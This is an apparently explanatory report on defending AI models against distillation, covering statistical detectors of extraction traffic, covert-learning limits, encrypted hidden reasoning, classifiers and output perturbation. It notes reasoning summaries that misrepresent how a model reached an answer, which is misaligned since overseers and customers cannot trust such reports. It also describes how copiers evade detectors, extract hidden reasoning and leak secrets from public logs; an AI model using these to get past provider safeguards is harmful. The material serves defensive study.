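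Distillers can also make data collection look like ordinary use. In Moonshot's relay, real customers wrote the follow-up questions. The conversations Xiaomi replayed would also have contained natural follow-ups, even though nobody was waiting for Claude's answers.

Some services offer zero data retention, meaning they do not store what customers send or receive. Anthropic found that a platform for life-science researchers in unsupported regions had used such a service to hide the content of its traffic. Without stored requests, an investigator cannot compare past prompts across accounts or weeks.

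The clearest evidence of collection may come from a distiller's other work, such as the distillation software that SenseTime wrote with Claude. Alibaba also used Claude to develop systems for training its own models. But a distiller could avoid leaving this evidence by using a different model for its engineering.

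## Statistical tests for extraction traffic

A statistical test for extraction traffic compares a batch of requests with a record of ordinary traffic and raises an alarm if the difference is too large to be chance. Investigators using one don't have to know in advance what a campaign looks like, as they do when they search for repeated templates or shared payment cards. In experiments, the best of these tests caught nearly all simulated attacks that made up at least a tenth of the traffic. There is much less evidence about how often it would flag honest customers whose work is unusual.

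### An early test for image classifiers

In *PRADA* (2018), Juuti, Szyller and colleagues described what they believed to be the first general test for model extraction. At the time, people copying image classifiers often started with a few real images and used a program to generate many more by altering them in small, controlled steps. PRADA checks for traces of those steps.

PRADA measures the distance between each new image from a customer and the most similar earlier image in the same class. For natural images, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), but altered images produce spikes because many of their distances are almost equal. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is close to 1 for a bell curve. It raises an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold.

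On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.96. At that threshold, it took 120 queries to detect an attack that altered real images, about 20 more than the attacker had used for the unaltered ones. On a road-sign classifier, PRADA missed one attack at a threshold of 0.87. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught the attack but also caused many false alarms for a simulated self-driving car, which sends a series of very similar photographs as it approaches a sign. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA might not be reliable in every setting. They also noted that a copier could avoid detection by spreading queries over enough accounts.

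PRADA does not work well on text. When Liu and colleagues applied it to language-model queries in 2026, it flagged 51.6% of the streams from benign users and 49.0% of those from attackers, so an alarm was no evidence of an attack. *D-ADD* (2025) explains that PRADA suits attacks that mix original images with synthetic ones. Someone copying a language model can send ordinary sentences, and there is no reason to expect spikes in the distances between them.

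### Comparing new traffic with old

Liu and colleagues' own detector makes no assumption about how an attacker produces queries. It judges a traffic window, which is a batch of requests from one account or many, in four steps:

1. A sentence encoder, a small language model, turns each request into a list of numbers. These serve as the coordinates of a point, and requests with similar meanings end up close together.
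2. The provider takes 1,000 pairs of batches from past traffic that it believes to be benign, and measures how much the two batches in each pair differ. The threshold is the value that 95% of these differences stay below.
3. When a new window arrives, the detector compares it with 20 batches of past traffic and averages the results.
4. If the average is above the threshold, the detector flags the whole window. It does not identify which requests are suspicious.

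The measure of difference is called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from the similarity k of two requests x and y:

k(x, y) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance between their points, and σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. (The detector averages the results for four values of σ.) Two identical requests have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. The squared discrepancy between a past batch X and a new window Y is then

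MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

The first mean covers all pairs of different requests in X, the second all such pairs in Y, and the third all pairs with one request from each. The score is the similarity within the two batches minus the similarity between them. If both batches come from the same source, a request resembles those in the other batch as much as those in its own, so the score is close to zero.

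Suppose the past batch contains two requests, one to shorten a cover letter and one to fix a spreadsheet formula, with a similarity of 0.3. The new window contains two questions about greatest common divisors, with a similarity of 0.9. Each question has a similarity of 0.1 to the cover letter request and 0.3 to the spreadsheet request, so the mean similarity between the batch and the window is 0.2. The score is 0.3 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. If the new window held requests for a soup recipe and a travel plan, and all the similarities were 0.3, the score would be 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.

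### Extraction queries hidden in ordinary traffic

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on fourteen pairs of attack and ordinary queries, with windows of 1,500 queries. It flagged 0.3% of the windows with no attack queries and every window in which attack queries made up 100%, 50% or 25%. It caught 93.7% of the windows with 10% attack queries and 59.0% of those with 5%, or 75 attack queries out of 1,500.

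Detection falls quickly as the attacker's share of traffic shrinks. If a share ρ of a window comes from an attacker and the rest from ordinary users, the expected score is ρ² times that of a pure attack window, so halving the share divides the expected score by four. In the example above, a score of 0.8 would shrink to 0.008 at a share of 10% and to 0.002 at 5%.

Larger windows improve detection because chance differences between two benign batches shrink as the batches grow. In a test on five of the pairs, the detector caught 1.2% of windows with a 5% attack share when each window held 100 queries, and 74.4% when each held 1,500. However, at the average rate of Alibaba's accounts on their busiest day, one account would take just under two days to fill a 1,500-query window. An account in Moonshot's relay, with fewer than six requests a day, would need about nine months. To catch a campaign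 like Moonshot's early, a provider has to combine traffic from related accounts, because combining accounts at random would dilute the attack with ordinary traffic.

The results behind the 59.0% average also varied widely with the type of attack. Some attacks sent random words, and others sent sentences from Wikipedia. When the ordinary traffic consisted of yes-or-no questions, the detector caught 90.7% of windows that contained 5% random words, but only 4.0% of those with 5% Wikipedia sentences. With another set of questions, the figures were 86.0% and 4.0%. A distiller who wants useful answers from a modern chatbot will send sensible prompts, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to how often the detector would catch a heavily diluted campaign.

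Liu and colleagues adapted six older methods, including PRADA, to the same windows. One of them, which measures how far each query lies from the centre of past traffic, scored 70.5% at a 5% share, better than MMD. But it flagged 14.2% of the benign windows, and the other five flagged between 7.3% and 16.8%.

### When the reference data contains an attack

The method depends on past traffic being free of extraction. A provider cannot be sure of this, since a campaign may already be under way when it collects the data. Liu and colleagues mixed attack queries into the reference data and recalculated the threshold. The table gives the share of windows that the detector then flagged:

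| Attack queries in the reference data | Benign windows | Windows with 5% attack queries | Windows with 10% attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

(The top row differs slightly from the main results because this test used only one of the three random seeds.)

When attack queries made up 10% of the reference, the detector flagged almost every clean window and missed every window that also contained 10% attack queries. This happened because the expected score depends on the square of the difference between the shares of attack queries in the window and the reference. A clean window compared with a reference containing 5% attack queries therefore has the same expected score as a window containing 5% attack queries compared with a clean reference. The detector flagged about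 60% of windows in both cases.

A provider could use old reference data that it trusts, but customers' questions change over time. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested several detectors on a public log of about a million users' messages to a chatbot. Thresholds set once on the early weeks of the log gave false alarms in 12% of later cases, when the target was 1%. Recent reference data reduces this problem but is more likely to include an extraction campaign that the provider has not noticed.

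### Copiers who adapt

A copier who knows about the detector can choose queries that look more like ordinary traffic. Liu and colleagues tried two ways of doing this against a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. At a 5% share, detection fell from 84% to 70% with one method and to 78% with the other. At 10% and above, the detector still flagged every window.

The copy's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to about 67%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the copy lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing. This result comes from a single task and a simple classifier, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a more determined copier might do better.

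Khilar found that evading detection similarly reduced an attacker's gains in a test with school mathematics, but only when the student model lacked the skill. One small student, which could solve 3.5% of the problems at the start, gained 10.4 percentage points from 3,000 mathematics prompts. Khilar's detectors caught that campaign in most weeks. Of the campaigns that escaped every detector, the most successful gained 4.4 points.

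A second student already had most of the skill and only needed to learn how to present its answers. It gained 9.8 points from 100 prompts, and natural-looking prompts worked just as well. The companies accused of distillation in 2026 already have strong models, so for many skills they may be closer to this second case and would lose little by disguising their prompts.

### What a false positive rate of 0.3% means

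The detector flagged 0.3% of benign windows, or about six out of 2,100. A threshold set at the 95th percentile might be expected to flag about 5%, and with only one reference batch per window the rate was 5.3%. Comparing each window with 20 batches evens out chance differences, so the average rarely reaches a threshold that comes from single comparisons. This reduced false positives without reducing detection.

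The greater problem is that the benign windows came from the same set of queries as the reference data. For each pair, Liu and colleagues put 80% of the ordinary queries into the reference data and drew the benign test windows from the other 20%. If the reference data consisted of film reviews, so did the benign windows. The 0.3% is therefore the false alarm rate for customers who send the same mixture of requests as the reference data.

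Real customers' requests are not random samples of a provider's traffic. If a museum used the API to translate 1,500 pages of eighteenth-century ships' logs, its window would contain almost nothing but old nautical prose, which is rare in the general traffic. The museum's score would be high for the same reason an attacker's is, since the calculation uses only the text of the requests and not their purpose.

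The experiments suggest that the detector could also flag honest customers. In twelve of the fourteen pairs, the attack queries came from Wikipedia text, and the detector flagged every window that contained only attack queries. A customer who wanted summaries of encyclopedia articles could send much the same sentences. In another pair, the attacker and the ordinary users sent questions from the same public collection, but the attacker put them into a template. The detector flagged every window containing the attacker's queries, even when they made up only 5% of it. It probably detected the template, and many honest customers also use templates.

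Khilar's tests support this concern. On the chatbot log, MMD raised false alarms in 11.6% of the windows that contained no campaign, although its threshold was meant to allow only 1%. Khilar was proposing a rival test, so the comparison is not neutral, and messages to a chatbot differ from API traffic. The rival test raised false alarms in only 0.7% of windows overall. But when Khilar added a benign group of three or ten accounts running a standard set of mathematics problems, as a company might do to evaluate a model, the test flagged the group in about 80% of weeks, about as often as it caught distillation. A test with a low average false alarm rate can therefore have a very high rate for a particular kind of customer.

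The number of test windows can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In one experiment, Khilar counted no false alarms in 960 windows. If the windows were independent, the true false-alarm rate would very probably be below 0.3%. But they came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week are similar, so the result supports only an upper limit of about 12%. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' 2,100 windows came from at most ten sets of ordinary queries.

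*Let Them Steal* (2026) includes a more relevant check, but for a different detector, which looks at the length, keywords and timing of requests in a session. It simulated four kinds of heavy user, including a medical student who asks for one definition after another. No session set off an alarm, but one profile's 95th percentile was 0.57, close to the threshold of 0.6, and the researchers had invented the users. For MMD, a provider could go further by leaving all of a real customer's requests out of the reference data and checking whether the detector flags them. Repeating this for every large customer would show which kinds of work the detector mistakes for extraction.

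### What no test of the queries can detect

If an honest group's requests follow the same statistical pattern as a campaign's, a test cannot catch the campaign without also flagging the group. Khilar shows that the test can then catch the campaign in at most a fraction α/π of weeks, where π is the probability that such a group appears in a given week and α is the highest weekly false alarm rate the provider will accept. For example, if a matching group appears in 5% of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the test can flag that group, and therefore the campaign, at most 20% of the time.

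Moonshot's relay may come close to this situation, because real customers wrote the requests. An account that mixes several people's conversations could still differ from a normal one, for example by jumping between unrelated subjects. Khilar did not test any relays.

A relay works only for a company that already has users. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, considered whether a copier could instead design queries that reveal nothing to an observer. Their example is a biologist who has to run experiments in a laboratory where anyone can watch, but who wants to be the only one to learn from the results. They call a method of learning covert if it meets two conditions:

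- **Completeness:** the learner very probably ends up with a model almost as good as the best one of the type it is looking for.
- **Privacy:** an efficient program could produce a convincing imitation of all the queries and answers from random examples alone, without knowing what type of model the learner wants. "Convincing" means that no efficient observer can tell the imitation from the real thing.

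An observer who uses an efficient program to analyze a covert learner's queries finds out no more than they could from random examples. (An efficient program is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.) Covert learning is only useful for functions that are hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn from chosen queries.

Canetti and Karchmer built such methods on a puzzle called Learning Parity with Noise. Someone picks a secret set of positions in a string of bits. The solver receives random strings, each labeled "odd" or "even" according to the number of ones in the secret positions. If the secret positions are the first and third, the label for 101 is "even" and the label for 110 is "odd". Simple algebra reveals the secret when all the labels are correct, but when a fraction are wrong at random, nobody knows an efficient method for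 long strings. Some encryption schemes rely on no such method existing.

A covert learner disguises each query by adding a mask made from a puzzle whose secret it chose. The masked query looks like a random string to anyone without the secret. In the simplest case, where the target function is itself a noisy parity, the learner can work out how the mask changed each answer and undo the change. For more complicated functions, it cannot decode the answers one by one, but it can still recover what it needs from all of them together.

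Canetti and Karchmer showed that this works for decision trees of moderate size, which reach an answer through a series of tests on the input. The proof assumes that the puzzle is hard even for algorithms that run much longer than efficient ones.

Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) then applied the idea to defences that try to detect extraction by analysing queries. Such a defence is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches copiers and stops them from reproducing the model. Under the same assumption about the puzzle, if a model is equivalent to a decision tree of moderate size, no efficient defence can be sound while meeting even a basic form of completeness. Roughly, a defence that lets honest queries through must also let disguised extraction queries through, because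 telling them apart would amount to solving the puzzle.

The result rules out a guarantee against every possible copier. A test can still catch copiers who take no such precautions.

The theorem does not directly apply to large language models. It concerns functions that map strings of bits to a simple answer, and nobody has shown that a language model is equivalent to a decision tree of moderate size. Disguised queries also have to look like those of honest users. Random bits may be normal input for some classifiers, but random text sent to a chatbot would stand out immediately.

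More importantly, distillers have little need for covert learning. It hides carefully chosen queries for tasks where random examples are not enough, but a language model can learn a great deal from a teacher's answers to ordinary requests. Khilar's limit on matching traffic is therefore more relevant to language models, and it does not depend on an unproven assumption about a puzzle.

A later paper, *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023), describes a learner that splits its queries among several servers, much as a distiller might split requests among a developer's API and several clouds. The method hides the queries only from observers who lack the records of at least one server. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) points out that this version needs no assumption that a problem is hard to compute. However, the method covers only a limited class of mathematical functions.

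These limits all concern the queries and answers, so evidence from accounts, payments and timing can still reveal a campaign. For example, Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, started with a fifth of a simulated campaign's accounts and ranked the others above most unrelated accounts using only requests' start and end times.

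## Protecting the model's hidden reasoning

Even if a provider fails to recognise a distiller, it can hide the model's reasoning, which is the output distillers want most. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic considers transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data a distiller can collect. The Frontier Model Forum also considers reasoning extraction one of the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that new protections had made reasoning much harder to extract. But distillers can also train on a substitute for the hidden reasoning, which limits how much protection hiding it provides.

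### Why distillers want the reasoning

A student that sees the teacher's reasoning can imitate the method as well as the result. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, call this "a far denser supervision signal". There is also simply more text, about seven times as much in OpenAI's sample record. Reasoning also includes wrong turns and their corrections, which a finished answer usually leaves out. (OpenAI's study of hacking skills suggests that further training can erase much of this advantage.)

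Providers also have a safety reason for hiding the reasoning. Developers train models to keep dangerous information out of their answers, but may avoid training the reasoning itself, because this could make it less useful for monitoring the model. The reasoning can therefore contain information that the answer omits. In an example from Panfilov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 gave carmakers harmless advice on preventing theft, while its reasoning went through the weaknesses that thieves exploit.

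### From visible steps to summaries

When OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, it hid their reasoning and showed customers a summary written by a second model. PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'* quotes the company's reasons, which included user experience, monitoring and "competitive advantage". Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* explains that, for monitoring, OpenAI wanted its staff to be able to read the model's actual reasoning, without training the model to keep it fit for the public.

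Anthropic and Google now also withhold their models' full reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues compared some of the summaries with the original reasoning and found that they can be misleading. For a geometry problem from a mathematics competition, Claude's summary described an orderly derivation that started with the law of cosines, but Claude had recognised the problem and stated the correct answer, 60, before doing any of the work. A student model trained on the summary would learn from a false account of how Claude reached the answer, and a customer using the summary to check Claude's work would be misled by the same account.

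### Why customers receive reasoning they cannot read

A model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task. Suppose a coding agent works out why a test is failing and then calls a tool to open a file. The file's contents arrive in a new request, and without its earlier reasoning the model would have to diagnose the problem again. The provider therefore encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer's program, which returns it with the next request. This saves the provider from storing the reasoning from every conversation, which would take a lot of space.

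Providers have not published the details of their encryption. Panfilov and colleagues infer that they use a standard method called authenticated encryption, which produces a block with four parts:

- a header, which may name the model and the key that the provider used
- a nonce, which is a number used only once, so that encrypting the same text twice gives different results
- the encrypted reasoning
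- an authentication tag, which is a short code that the provider calculates from the other parts with a secret key

When the customer sends a block back, the provider recalculates its tag. If someone has changed even one character, the new tag will not match the original and the API can reject the block. The customer cannot read the reasoning or replace it with an invented version.

In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The providers blocked those methods after the researchers reported them. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI investigated and confirmed the findings. The cryptographer Matthew Green had reported an underlying weakness in May, but he says the providers did not acknowledge that it had security implications.

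### Passwords in public logs

Developers sometimes publish complete records of their work with coding agents so that others can reproduce it. They can delete passwords from the visible text, but they cannot check the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such records from the websites GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered the reasoning from 315,320 blocks. In sessions by real users, they found 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 30 personal email addresses, among other things. (Many of the remaining records came from benchmarks, which often contain the details of invented people.)

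Only 0.3% of the blocks contained sensitive information, but a session can have many blocks, and 4.9% of sessions contained at least one real sensitive item. These figures are approximate because an AI model did the labelling. In real users' sessions, 64 of the 704 sensitive items in the reasoning appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some may have got there because the user asked the model to remove secrets from the session, and the model listed them in its reasoning while working out what to delete.

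Better protection for new reasoning does not automatically cover blocks that are already public. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers retire the old encryption keys and refuse to process any block made with them. This would also prevent customers from resuming old sessions, so the researchers suggest a transition period in which customers could exchange old blocks for new ones if they prove the sessions were theirs. They advise anyone who publishes session records to remove the reasoning blocks entirely if the agent has handled private information.

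### Tying reasoning to its source

An authentication tag proves that a block is genuine. The repairs add checks that the block came back from the right account, in the right conversation, and to a model allowed to read it.

The simplest check is the account check, in which the provider includes the account's identifier when it calculates the tag, and the API rejects the block if a different account sends it. This prevents strangers from using blocks they find in public logs. It does little to stop a distiller who collected the reasoning through their own account, because the identifiers match.

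To tie a block to its conversation, the provider can use a hash function, H, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Two different texts will almost never have the same fingerprint. Panfilov and colleagues propose that each new block should carry a fingerprint that depends on the previous one. Leaving out some random numbers that they add for security, the formula is

fingerprint in block n + 1 = H(account, conversation, H(reasoning in block n))

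If someone changes the reasoning in block n, or moves block n + 1 to another conversation, the fingerprint will no longer match.

A strict version of this check would interfere with normal work, because customers split a conversation to try two approaches, delete old turns to shorten it, or switch to a cheaper model halfway through. The researchers therefore suggest that providers usually check only whether the remaining blocks are in the right order. They expect this to make extraction considerably more expensive but not impossible.

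The check on models matters because a model must be able to read a piece of reasoning to continue from it. If several models can read the same reasoning, an attacker can target the least protected one.

OpenAI has applied both kinds of restriction to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released in November. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that if someone changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed from it. Older models with weaker safeguards cannot read the new models' reasoning.

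Anthropic's rules differ between models, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, API accounts opened since August 31 cannot change certain parts of the earlier conversation, and older models cannot read the reasoning. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that sent the original request can use the reasoning. Applying a rule only to new accounts avoids breaking existing customers' software, but a distiller might get around the rule with a stolen key to an older account.

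A provider could store the reasoning on its own servers and send the customer only a random reference number. This would be safer but would require more storage and a more complicated API. The provider could also delete the reasoning after each turn, as some models' settings allow, but then the model might have to repeat work.

### Refusals and classifiers

Encryption and these checks cannot fully protect the reasoning, because the provider has to decrypt it before the model can use it. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is at most "semi-hidden" unless the model resists every attempt to make it reveal what it has read.

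OpenAI uses adversarial training to make its models more resistant to attacks. Adversarial training generally means attacking a model, adding the successful attacks to its training data with a refusal as the correct response, and repeating the process with the new version. The model may still fail on an attack unlike any it has seen.

The classifiers that screen requests and outputs provide a second check that does not depend on the model's own judgement. The provider has the hidden reasoning, so it can check an output for leaks by comparing the two word for word. A translation or paraphrase would pass that comparison, so the classifier also has to recognise the content.

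Many applications stream an answer, so the customer receives it piece by piece while the model is still writing. If the classifier waits until the answer is complete, the reasoning may already have left the provider's servers. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI therefore added checks that hold back streamed text if it might expose reasoning. OpenAI also said at the time that it needed more checks to prevent attacks involving the output of tools.

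### A cheap screen and a costlier judge

A large classifier makes fewer mistakes than a small one but costs more to run, which adds up when a provider has to check every exchange. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier against attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. It has explained how such a system works in a description of another one, which blocks requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

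1. While Claude processes an exchange, its network produces large sets of numbers called activations. A probe, which is a very small classifier, uses them to estimate whether the exchange is suspicious. This costs almost nothing because Claude has to compute the activations anyway.
2. If the probe finds nothing suspicious, the customer gets the answer as usual.
3. If it does, a larger classifier reads the request and the answer together. The system combines its result with the probe's to decide whether to block the exchange.

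Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. Suppose the probe flags 2% of a million harmless exchanges, or 20,000, and the second stage wrongly blocks 1% of those. Then 200 harmless exchanges are blocked, or 0.02% of the total. If the second stage adds 50% to the cost of each exchange it examines, the average cost rises by 1%, plus the small cost of running the probe.

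But the second stage can't catch an attack that the probe has missed. If the probe catches 95% of attacks and the second stage catches 95% of those it receives, the whole system catches about 90%. A provider will therefore want a very sensitive probe, even if it raises more false alarms.

Anthropic reports that this two-stage system adds only about 1% to computing. Its first system against weapons-related requests added 23.7%. A later classifier that read requests and answers together cut successful attacks by more than half but used 50% more computing. During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two-stage system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Testers made 198,000 attempts to get past it and found one high-risk vulnerability.

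These results may not carry over to distillation. A question about nerve gas is suspicious because of its subject, but a distiller can ask for the reasoning behind an answer on any subject, and a student who wants help with homework can ask for the same thing.

### What the 2026 figures measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published two figures on how well their protections work:

| Who measured it | What the figure counts | Before | After |
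|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October | Reasoning tokens that distillers extracted from Claude | Starting level | 90 to 99% lower |
| Anthropic, October | Harmless traffic that its extraction classifier wrongly flags | Not applicable | Under 0.1% |
| OpenAI, November | Successful attacks on reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI, November | Successful attacks on reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

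Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes the first result as "early evidence" and refers to "data harvested by distillers". The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* specifies that the figure counts reasoning tokens, so the figure does not show whether distillers collected fewer ordinary answers or how much less their student models learned.

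The figure comes from real campaigns, so it reflects what distillers did. But Anthropic can only count the extraction it recognises. If distillers switched to a method its monitoring missed, the measured amount would fall even if the real amount did not. KultureGeek adds that the distillers may have moved to other providers.

A percentage reduction also does not show how much the distillers still get. If they had been extracting 100 billion reasoning tokens, a 90% reduction would leave 10 billion, more than the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates for R1's supervised fine-tuning. A 99% reduction would leave 1 billion.

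Several measures contributed to the reduction, so it doesn't show how well the classifier or the new restrictions on reasoning work on their own. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign began. It limits how much persistent abusers can use the API and charges for some blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts more expensive.

Anthropic's false positive rate of under 0.1% probably refers to requests, since Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* mentions it when discussing legitimate requests that the filters reject. If so, a customer who sends 100,000 legitimate requests a day would have fewer than 100 wrongly rejected on average, though the errors could be concentrated among customers with unusual work. The rate does not measure how many extraction attempts the classifier catches,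 and Anthropic says only that the system is about as robust as its safeguards against helping to build bioweapons, according to The Straits Times.

Anthropic measured both figures itself, without an independent audit. Clubic reports that Anthropic does not know how long the protections will withstand new techniques.

OpenAI's figures come from a laboratory test. Six AI models attacked its systems automatically, adapting to the responses but without access to the systems' inner workings, and OpenAI pooled the results. The test compared GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones, so both the model and the safeguards differed. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI is also adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra.

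If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would now need about 500 attempts to recover one piece of earlier reasoning, compared with about two before. For current reasoning, the number would rise from about four to about 111. Current reasoning is probably harder to protect because tying it to an account or conversation helps little while the model is still answering the request that produced it. The main defenses left are refusals and classifiers.

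Even a low success rate may be enough for a distiller who needs only one method to reuse. If 0.2% of the 12,000 techniques that one company tried on Claude had worked, the company would have had 24 to choose from. (OpenAI's attackers adapted as they went, so their success rate may not apply to such a search.) The provider would have to notice that a successful technique was being reused and block it before the distiller collected much. OpenAI's test did not measure how quickly OpenAI can do this, and it did not include human attackers.

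### Reasoning that another model reconstructs

None of these protections stops distillers from generating a substitute for the hidden reasoning. Tingwei Zhang, John Morris and Vitaly Shmatikov used a separate model to write plausible reasoning that fits a teacher's visible answers and summaries. In March 2026, they reported that one student model scored 76.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, after training on this material, compared with 68.4% after training on the teacher's answers alone.

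The size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison. The teacher here was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, which the researchers also trained on several alternatives. The table includes JEEBench, a set of problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges:

| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 71.2% | 28.3% |
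| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning, reconstructed with the help of R1 | 76.0% | 43.7% |

Training a student directly on the summaries worked very badly, so the summaries did protect GPT-5.4 mini against the most obvious way of using them. Training on reconstructed reasoning worked much better, but it raised the student's MATH500 score by less than five points. On JEEBench, the student did no better than one trained on R1's own reasoning, which anyone can obtain without querying GPT-5.4 mini. On a programming test, the student scored 28.9% both before and after training.

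Another experiment shows more clearly how much hiding a model's reasoning protects it. The teacher was R1, whose reasoning is public, so the researchers could compare the real text with a reconstruction. They made the reconstruction with the help of a much weaker open model, which is closer to the situation of a distiller trying to catch up with a leading provider. R1's real reasoning raised the student's JEEBench score from 28.3% to 43.7%. The reconstruction raised it to 36.3%, so hiding the reasoning would have prevented only about half the gain. When the researchers reconstructed the reasoning from the answers alone, without summaries, the student reached just 29.7%. Withholding summaries as well would therefore have prevented most of the remaining gain, but customers would have lost their only view of the model's reasoning.

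These students were small, and a large company's model might gain more or less from the same material. The results still show that a provider cannot rely on concealment alone. Reconstruction needs only correct answers, so it would work even if nobody could extract the hidden reasoning. Limiting the number of requests remains useful even when the reasoning is hidden, because reconstruction improves with more answers. With GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, the student scored 67.0% on MATH500 after 5,000 requests and 80.8% after 15,000.

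## Changing outputs so that they teach less or can be traced

A provider that hides its model's reasoning still has to send out answers, and distillers can train on those. Output perturbation means changing the answers so that they stay useful to read but teach a student model less. Several such methods did well in their first tests but much worse once researchers assumed a distiller who made a modest effort to get around them. A watermark instead lets the student learn but leaves a statistical trace in it that the provider can look for later.

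### Antidistillation sampling

A model usually has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence, and some are worse than others for training a student. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make the teacher choose the worse ones more often. The provider does not know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy student.

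The direct approach would be to train the proxy on each possible next token and check whether it got worse at, for example, mathematics. With tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, this would take tens of thousands of training steps for every token of the answer. Savani and colleagues found a much cheaper approximation:

1. **Make two copies of the proxy.** The provider measures the proxy's loss on a set of problems and calculates g, the direction in which a small change to the weights θ raises that loss fastest. It moves one copy slightly in this direction, which makes it worse at the problems, and the other slightly in the opposite direction, which makes it better. This happens only once.
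2. **Score every possible next token.** While the teacher writes, both copies read the text so far. A token gets a high score if the worse copy considers it likelier than the better copy does, because training on it would push a student towards the worse copy.
3. **Tilt the teacher's choice.** The software adds the scores, multiplied by a strength λ (lambda), to the teacher's own log probabilities and picks the next token from the result.

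The two formulas are

score(token) = [log p(token; θ + εg) − log p(token; θ − εg)] / 2ε

new probability ∝ exp(log p_teacher(token) / T + λ × score(token))

Here ε is the size of the small change and T is the temperature. If λ is 0, the teacher writes as usual.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the teacher gives 80% to one word and 20% to another, the scores are −1 and +2, and T is 1. With λ at 0.1, the second word's probability rises from 20% to 25%, and with λ at 0.5 it rises to 53%. If the teacher had given the second word only 0.1%, a λ of 0.5 would have raised it to just 0.4%. The method therefore mostly changes the text where the teacher gives more than one word a substantial probability.

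Savani and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, with a student from a different model family than the proxy. When the teacher's accuracy fell from 90% to 89%, the student's fell from 65% to 56%. Libon and colleagues describe stronger settings as lowering student accuracy by about 40% and teacher accuracy by 20%. At those settings, the student did worse than before distillation. Simply making the teacher's choices more random was far less efficient, since the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before its student did that badly.

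Still, a teacher that solves 70% of the problems instead of 90% makes three times as many mistakes, which few paying customers would accept. The altered answers can also be strange. In one example from Libon and colleagues, the teacher correctly solves a problem about tennis balls and then starts writing about an unusually warm winter in Wisconsin.

### A cheaper method

Antidistillation sampling runs the proxy twice for every token. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, found that it took 2.9 times as long as normal generation on GSM8K and 3.9 times as long on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They propose a method called product of experts, which runs an unmodified proxy once per token and multiplies its probabilities with the teacher's:

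new probability ∝ p_teacher(token)^(1 − γ) × p_proxy(token)^γ

The setting γ (gamma) runs from 0, which leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged, to 1, which uses only the proxy's. With γ at 0.5, if the teacher gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10% and the proxy gives them 40% and 60%, the new probabilities are about 71% and 29%.

The idea is that a student model learns most from text to which a strong model assigns a much higher probability than a weak model does, so the provider should send out less of that text. Generating answers this way took 1.6 times as long as normal on GSM8K. An AI judge found the resulting reasoning easier to check than text from antidistillation sampling, and a person who rated 30 of the answers mostly agreed.

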